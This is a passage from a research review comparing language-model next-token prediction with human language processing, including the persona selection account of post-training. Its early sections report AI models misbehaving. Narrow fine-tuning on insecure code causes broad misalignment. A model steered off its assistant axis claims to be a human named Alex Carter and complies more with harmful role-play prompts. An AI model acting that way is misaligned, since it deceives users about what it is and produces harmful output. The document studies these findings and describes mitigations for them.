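Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use this idea to explain what post-training does to a base model. Next-token prediction teaches the model to predict many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user receives. The idea goes back to essays such as "Simulators", but Marks and colleagues make the more specific prediction that fine-tuning on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

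A simple calculation shows how narrow training could have broad effects. Suppose a model gives a probability of 99% to the Assistant being an honest programmer, who adds a security flaw to one program in a thousand. The other 1% goes to a malicious programmer, who does so half the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is

0.01 × 0.5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If the user asked for a flawed program, both programmers would probably write one, so the flaws would be almost no evidence of malice. Developers have found that changing the prompts to request flawed code prevents the broad misbehaviour, even when the code in the training examples stays the same. Marks and colleagues see this as support for their account, since only what the code implies about the speaker has changed.

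Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training. One feature that became more active also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how often the model misbehaved. Its response to those quotations suggests that fine-tuning reused a feature connected with characters in text.

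In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues examined when such features first appear. They studied four traits (evil, flattery, rudeness and humour) in checkpoints from the training of Olmo 3's base model. For each trait, they had the model continue descriptions of a person with the trait and of a person without it, then subtracted the average activity in the second case from the average in the first.

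Usable directions appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour developed much more slowly than the one for evil. Adding directions from early checkpoints to the activations of the fully post-trained model still made its answers express the corresponding trait more strongly. The directions changed a good deal during pretraining, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end.

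Base models can therefore predict text using directions that remain effective after post-training. It is less clear whether these directions represent whole characters. An "evil" direction might partly represent cruel subject matter or hostile wording, and either would also make answers seem more evil.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested what happens when developers write the character they want into the training text from the start. On a multiple-choice test of the character's values, the resulting base model scored 52.1% and an ordinary one scored 49.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training had connected the character to the assistant. This fits the selection account, in which a base model can contain a character without acting as that character by default.

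### The assistant axis

If post-training selects a character, the model's activity should show which character is speaking. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. They averaged the activity for each role and found the directions in which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction had bards, ghosts and similar figures towards one end and reviewers, analysts and consultants towards the other. The models' normal assistant activity was close to the reviewers' end.

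They then calculated a direction that distinguishes the assistant from other roles:

assistant axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity across the other roles

Moving a model's activity along this axis changed who seemed to be speaking. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 normally gave its real name and developer. After a push away from the assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed over a decade of experience in software. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushes towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a dangerous character.

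Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activity of two base models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, as the models continued sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models towards the assistant end made them describe more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore seems to draw on human characters that the models learned to predict during pretraining.

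This is some of the best evidence that a representation of the speaker affects next-token prediction, but it is incomplete. The researchers took the axis from post-trained models and shifted the activity along it artificially. They did not show that the base models produce this activity themselves after reading a consultant's words and then use it to predict the next ones. The main direction was nearly identical in Gemma 2's base and post-trained versions, but both had processed text written by the post-trained version, which may account for part of the similarity.

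The models also moved along the axis during conversations. Coding and writing tasks kept them near the assistant end, but emotional conversations and discussions about an AI's inner life moved them away. The latest user message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.53–0.77, compared with 0.10). So post-training doesn't permanently fix the character, and the model seems to keep adjusting it to recent text.

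Lu and colleagues stopped activity on the axis from falling below its usual range. This cut harmful answers to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% and barely lowered scores on four tests of ability.

### Evidence against simple selection

The strictest form of the selection account treats a post-trained model as a pure predictor that has received evidence about one character. Marks and colleagues describe results that don't fit this account. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide the next task. The task would be a harmless probability problem on heads and a plan to poison a city's water on tails. The text stopped partway through the user's message, just before the result of the toss.

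The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the task that Claude prefers, while its base model typically gave probabilities close to 50%. The Assistant's preferences should have no effect on a coin that someone else is tossing. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may influence everything the model predicts, but there are other possible explanations, including that the network itself has acquired preferences.

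Post-trained models can still behave like ordinary predictors outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat markers, it continued with the formatting code of a programming notebook. It treated the request as a fragment of a file, and this rough inference about the source determined the whole continuation. We can't tell from a single example which internal features were responsible.

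Post-training also creates some new features. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, and these often related to refusals or the markers between chat turns. This figure may understate the change if dictionaries capture familiar features more easily than new ones.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contained no direct evidence about the Assistant. The Assistant still took on traits from characters it resembled. What a model learns about one character can therefore spread to others, so selecting the Assistant doesn't isolate it from them.

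Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that playing a role doesn't fully replace the assistant either. They used a sparse dictionary to compare the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 when it answered normally, played an assigned role such as a teacher or a dog, and wrote a story. When the researchers strengthened certain features, the output became more like an assistant's. For example, it included offers of help or comments on how to play the part. In the middle and later layers, these features were active during normal answers and role-play, but not in stories.

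An assigned role therefore seems to be built partly on top of the assistant, while a character in a story is more independent of it. The interventions show that the features can bring the assistant back into a role, but they covered only five features in the middle layer and two in the later one, and another language model judged their effects.

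## How this differs from human language processing

People also predict words as they read and listen, so researchers can compare human predictions with a model's. A good model of human language processing should predict which words slow readers down, which mistakes readers make and what they have forgotten a few pages later. Its internal activity should correspond to brain activity, and it should learn from the amount of language a child hears. Log loss on a corpus measures none of this, and models match people less well in some of these ways as their loss falls.

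### A prediction contest between people and models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) used two online games to compare people with language models at predicting the next token. In the first game, players saw the start of a random web text and guessed the most likely next token. The site then showed the correct token and asked for the next one. The 60 players, who were paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same texts, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player.

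Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. An earlier test by Goldstein and colleagues with a podcast transcript had a similar result. The pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

Tokens put the human players at a disadvantage because people don't learn to read in pieces of words. Shlegeris and colleagues left out line breaks and other invisible tokens, which players couldn't enter. When they counted only whole-word tokens, the gap between players and models shrank considerably. But this filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do, so it is unclear how much of the change came from removing word pieces.

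A first guess reveals nothing about the rest of a person's probabilities, which log loss also depends on. Nobody can list probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second game asked for comparisons. Each of its 54 players saw a short passage and two possible next tokens, one from the real text and one generated by the smallest GPT-2. They chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first token was the real one. In principle, enough comparisons determine the probability a person gives the real token:

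probability of the real token = 1 ÷ (sum over all tokens of how likely each is, relative to the real one)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and a player thinks one of the alternatives is half as likely as the real token and the other is a quarter as likely. These relative likelihoods add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, so the player gives the real token a probability of 1/1.75, or about 0.57. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the full sum from about ten tokens per passage. They also had to adjust the rewards, because a player who couldn't tell GPT-2's tokens from real ones would otherwise have had reason to answer 50% every time.

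People did worse than the smallest GPT-2 on this measure too, but the result is less reliable than the first. The calculation assumes that all players have the same probabilities and play the game optimally, and some players found the scoring confusing. Log loss also heavily penalises overconfidence, so part of the human loss comes from people's difficulty in putting numbers on their beliefs.

A more general objection is that the players were beginners. Researchers call a Go program superhuman when it beats professionals who have trained for years. These players had a few hours at most to learn an odd game. With years of training, some people might beat small models, though Shlegeris and colleagues doubt that even the best could beat much larger ones. The objection matters more for judging the limits of human ability than for describing ordinary reading, since almost nobody has had this training.

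People predicted text less well than GPT-2 in the contest, even though they write more coherent text. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to assign a probability to every possible continuation, including details of format and wording that don't affect whether the text makes sense. This supports the modest version of Yudkowsky's claim, that being a human is not enough to do a language model's task.

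### Surprisal and reading time

People read predictable words faster, so reading times give evidence about their predictions without asking them to play an unfamiliar game. In self-paced reading experiments, each key press reveals the next word, and the computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking experiments, a camera records how long the eyes stay on each word.

Researchers then need to know how predictable each word was. The traditional method is to ask people to complete a sentence such as "I purchased a" and count their answers. This works badly for unlikely words, as Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. Measuring how much more predictable "cassowary" is than another rare answer could take millions of participants. A language model gives a surprisal for any word immediately.

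To test these surprisals, researchers fit a regression that predicts reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and position. They then add surprisal:

predicted reading time = prediction from simple properties + b × surprisal

If b were 5 milliseconds per bit, a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 (a surprisal of 10 bits) would take 45 milliseconds longer to read than one with a probability of 1 in 2 (1 bit). A model's fit is how much its surprisals improve the regression.

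In earlier studies, models that predicted text better also predicted human reading times better. From about 2022, studies of larger models found the reverse. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with up to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories and from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. Within each family, every increase in size made the fit to reading times worse. The regressions that predicted reading times from the models' output increasingly underestimated how long people spent on nouns and adjectives, and larger models did especially badly on names.

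Larger models are often trained on more data, so Oh and Schuler (2023) next separated the effects of size and data. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, they compared eight Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. Most of the models fitted human reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of their training. At that point, larger models did not fit consistently better or worse than smaller ones. By the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, larger models fitted worse.

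A model can also be too small. In a second experiment, Oh and Schuler trained networks smaller than any of the Pythia models. The smallest needed more text to reach their best fit and ended up fitting worse than slightly larger ones. Both experiments used only English, and the regressions did not include word frequency. Including it could change the exact position of the peak.

### Statistics of one and two words

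Michaelov and Levy proposed in March 2026 that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics, which models learn early in training before learning more complex ones. They used eye-tracking data from 470 people who read 55 short passages. They calculated each word's surprisal from six large corpora in several ways. The simplest used only the word's frequency, the next used how often the word follows the one before it, and others used up to four previous words.

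Word frequency and two-word statistics predicted reading times best, and each additional word of context made the predictions worse. Larger corpora did not make the one- and two-word statistics worse predictors, although more training does make transformers worse at predicting reading times.

Michaelov and Levy then followed the Pythia models through training. The models' surprisals were closest to two-word statistics, and fitted reading times best, at around 2 billion tokens. Across model sizes and stages of training, surprisals closer to two-word statistics also fitted reading times better, with a correlation of 0.993 for the time the eyes stay on a word before first leaving it. The pattern held in two other families of models and in data from 14 people who read a novel.

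One possible reason is the speed of reading. The eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs 110 to 150 milliseconds to prepare the movement. A reader therefore often starts preparing to leave a word less than half a second after first looking at the previous one. That is probably too soon to have fully worked the previous word into the meaning of the sentence, but a two-word prediction only requires knowing which word it was.

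This evidence is correlational, and a model changes in many other ways during training. Michaelov and Levy don't claim that people use only such shallow statistics. They cite Michaelov and Bergen (2026) on the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person encounters a word and is weaker for predictable words. Better language models predict the N400 better even as they predict reading times worse, so further training can improve a model's match to one human response while weakening its match to another.

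### Models that remember too much

Oh and Linzen attribute more of the difference between models and human readers to memory. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. Models can also memorise some passages after a handful of exposures. When a sentence begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never learned this fact or have forgotten it, so they slow down at a word the model predicts easily.

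A study by Škrjanec and Demberg (2026) fits this explanation. Some training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting the reading times of experts in those subjects, but too much made the predictions worse.

The second difference is in short-term memory. A transformer's attention can retrieve an exact word from thousands of words earlier, with no loss over time. When a passage repeats, a model may give nearly every repeated word a probability close to 1. People predict the repeated words much less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered the passage word for word.

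Sentences that strain human memory or lead readers to the wrong structure show the difference most clearly:

| Sentence | What people do | What transformers do |
|---|---|---|
| The old man the boat | Slow down sharply on finding that "man" is the verb | Predict only mild difficulty |
| The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt | Struggle to find the subject of "ate" | Fail to predict how much people slow down |
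| The keys on the table is rusty | Often accept it, having taken "table" as the subject | Make this kind of mistake much less often |

Oh and Linzen propose building models with more humanlike memory limits. To restrict long-term memory, developers could train models on less text, remove facts that most readers don't know, or change the training score to give partial credit for words similar in meaning to the correct one. Then a model that hadn't learned Presley's birthplace would learn to spread its probability over plausible cities. To restrict short-term memory, developers could make information about earlier words fade, make similar words interfere with each other, or return to recurrent networks, whose single running state can't hold every earlier word.

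The second idea already has some support. Several studies improved the fit to reading times by giving a model only a few recent words or making it attend more to them. But these changes also make a model's predictions more like simple word statistics, so the results fit Michaelov and Levy's explanation equally well. Thamma and Heilbron (2025) also found that a human-like fading memory helped transformers learn language but made them worse at predicting reading times.

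Oh and Linzen recommend an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would record people's reading times on factual sentences, then ask them which of the facts they already knew. If people who knew where Presley was born read "Tupelo" faster than people who didn't, background knowledge affects reading times. If reading times depend almost entirely on how often words and word pairs occur, that knowledge should make little difference.

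Language models can learn robust grammatical patterns without the trillions of words used to train commercial models. Models in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, learn them from 100 million words or fewer, about 40% of which is speech to children or text written for them. It isn't known whether such models also have more human-like memory.

### Predicting brain activity from a model

The best-known evidence that language models resemble people internally comes from brain recordings. Researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen to a text, then fit a linear probe that predicts the recording from a model's activity on the same text. They test the probe on text that wasn't used to fit it. Because brain recordings are noisy, researchers often compare the probe's accuracy with how well other people's recordings predict the same person's.

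In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models in this way. On one dataset, GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, accounted for 100% of the variation that could be explained given the noise in the data. This result encouraged the idea that the brain, like GPT-2, may have been optimised to predict the next word.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same data, in which people in a scanner read passages of three or four sentences. Earlier studies had shuffled the sentences before dividing them into fitting and test sets, so a test sentence often had a neighbour from the same passage in the fitting set. Because brain activity changes slowly, the recordings for neighbouring sentences were similar. Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no language, only which sentences were close together in time. With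 shuffled sentences, these features predicted the recordings better than GPT-2 XL did.

They then kept each passage whole, either in the fitting data or in the test data. GPT-2 XL now explained only about 3% of the total variation in the recordings, noise included, and much simpler features accounted for most of that:

| Features | Share of GPT-2 XL's success explained, first experiment | Second experiment |
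|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| The above plus a fixed vector for each word | 81% | 90% |
| The above plus word senses | 86% | 93% |
| The above plus sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

A fixed vector is the same wherever a word occurs, so most of the match did not depend on how GPT-2 XL combines words in context. The two experiments had only nine and six participants, and context might explain more with more data recorded from each person.

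### Where the brain match stops growing

In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used stricter tests, keeping whole stories or topics out of the fitting data. They followed eight Pythia models through 34 stages of training and compared them with five sets of brain recordings. The match to the brain recordings barely changed for the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, then levelled off for the remaining 290 billion or so. The match to reading times declined in the later stages.

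The brain match rose roughly in step with the models' grammar scores and was less closely related to their scores on knowledge and reasoning, which continued to improve. The recordings came from the language network, a set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, that responds strongly to sentences but not to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to these areas can lose their language and still do mathematics, so better reasoning would not obviously make a model match this network more closely. It might still make the model more like other parts of the brain, which the study did not test.

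Even untrained models, which have learned nothing about language, scored about half as well as trained ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to how a transformer combines information from different positions, and found that how it encodes position matters. Feghhi and colleagues have a simpler explanation for their own data, in which sentence length and position accounted for nearly everything an untrained GPT-2 XL could predict.

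Studies disagree on whether larger language models match the brain better. Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, compared 17 models with brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. They report that larger models and longer contexts bring the sequence of a model's computations closer to the brain's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, describes other studies in which brain predictions improved with model size. But larger models have longer internal vectors, which give the regression that predicts brain activity more numbers to use. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of features from every model, size no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*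 (2026) likewise reports no consistent gain between models of about 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, using recordings from 112 people who heard *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French.

### Whether a match means shared computation

A brain and a model could match because both respond to word meanings, even if they process sentences in different ways. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested this with Mandarin, English and French listeners. Models predicted brain activity well above chance in all three languages. If next-word prediction explained the match, the layers that matched the brain best should also have stood out on a measure based on surprisal, but they did not. This weakens the original interpretation of Schrimpf and colleagues' result, but not the evidence that models and brains match.

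Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, used a much stricter test. To pass, a model's activity had to predict brain recordings better than control features did, such as the same activity shifted in time. It also had to reproduce patterns of similarity between brains, lose specific predictions when Jia removed specific information, and match the recordings nearly as closely as they matched each other. None of the 146 comparisons passed. However, the analysis may not have been a strong test of models, because only 35 of 414 initial predictions correlated positively with the recordings. Jia also checked whether the method could detect a real match by treating one brain recording as if it were a model, and it did so in one dataset but not in another.

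*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers searched 18 language models for language-selective units, using the same test neuroscientists use to locate the language network in a person. Deleting these units harmed performance on language tests far more than deleting random ones. The selected units also matched the human language network better than random units did. The models therefore have parts that are especially important for language, but those parts may process language differently from the human network.

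*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes models trained to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models became worse at tasks involving grammar and meaning, and the paper concludes that matching the brain is necessary for language skill. A simpler reading is that both brain activity and these tasks depend on information about words and grammar, so training that hides this information from the regression that predicts brain activity also makes it harder to use elsewhere.

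Some of what a model learns has no clear human counterpart. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) gives predicting line breaks as an example, though it describes the similarities between models and human language processing as real. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character counting is a detailed case, since readers don't normally count the characters in a line of text.

### Impossible languages

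Another way to compare people with models is to ask which languages each learns easily. Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks rules that all human languages seem to follow. One such language would negate a sentence by adding a word after the third word, whatever the third word is. Human grammar depends on phrases and seems never to depend on counting words this way. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that if models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones, they are poor guides to how people learn.

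In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of English that are considered impossible as human languages. The models learned English more efficiently, which suggests that transformers share some of people's preferences, such as for related words to be close together.

Later tests with more languages gave less clear results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that models did not consistently separate real languages from impossible ones. They sometimes had a lower loss on invented languages that kept phrases together and word order fixed, but they generalised better to new cases of patterns found in real languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended Kallini and colleagues' method to other languages and alterations. Models learned the altered languages as well as the originals, and sometimes better.

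In these tests, a difference in loss between the original and altered languages may come from the languages themselves rather than from how the model learns. If an alteration reverses the tokens in every text, each original text becomes exactly one new text with the same probability, so an ideal predictor has the same total loss on both languages. Any difference in a real model's loss then comes from how the model learns. If the alteration shuffles the words at random, even an ideal predictor does worse, because it can't know the new order. If the alteration gives a fixed order to a language with flexible word order, an ideal predictor does better.

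*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites a related objection by Bowers (2025) that one of the test languages has no structure and so isn't a language, possible or impossible. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which models did not distinguish normal English from English written backwards. It concludes that models reveal nothing about how children learn. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and adds that models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do.

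The evidence from humans is less clear than this argument requires. Both sides cite a 2003 study by Musso and colleagues in which people learned real and impossible versions of Italian. Critics of language models cite the brain scans, in which a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares authors with the Kallini study, emphasizes that people learned the impossible version about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If people can learn an impossible language, a model's ability to learn one doesn't by itself show that it learns differently from them. The brain scans suggest that people may process impossible languages differently from real ones, and nobody has established whether models do too.

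*You Can't Fight in Here!* therefore recommends studying which unnatural languages models find easy or hard, and why, instead of looking for a single pass-or-fail result. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes a programme in which researchers would gradually change a model's design until it better separates possible languages from impossible ones. Models would be useful because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical, and adults in short experiments already know a real language.

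### The reply that brains are predictors too

Scott Alexander's February 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* challenges the idea that training on prediction sets models apart from people. It starts from the similarity between a model predicting tokens and a person predicting sense data. A child who hears a teacher say "three plus three is" can predict the next word reliably only by learning to add. On this account, both the child and the model learn addition through prediction.

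Alexander also gives a human counterpart to the curve Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. One research team has used ring-like shapes in many dimensions to describe cells that help track a person's location. Neither a person nor a model would be likely to report these shapes when asked how they worked something out.

The argument that a system can't really reason because it was trained to predict the next token would also count against people, if the theory of the predictive brain is right. The theory is influential, but a general principle of learning doesn't determine what each part of the brain does. The failure of surprisal to explain the match between brains and models illustrates this.

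Alexander accepts that people and models will differ in the algorithms they use to process language, perhaps in important ways. He attributes these differences to the prediction tasks each has learned from. A child hears speech while seeing, touching and acting on the things people are talking about, and may encounter 100 million words in 12 years. A model is trained on trillions of tokens produced by other people and machines, and can look back at thousands of them without losing any. Both may learn by correcting their predictions, but a person stumbles over "The old man the boat", while a transformer's surprisal barely rises.
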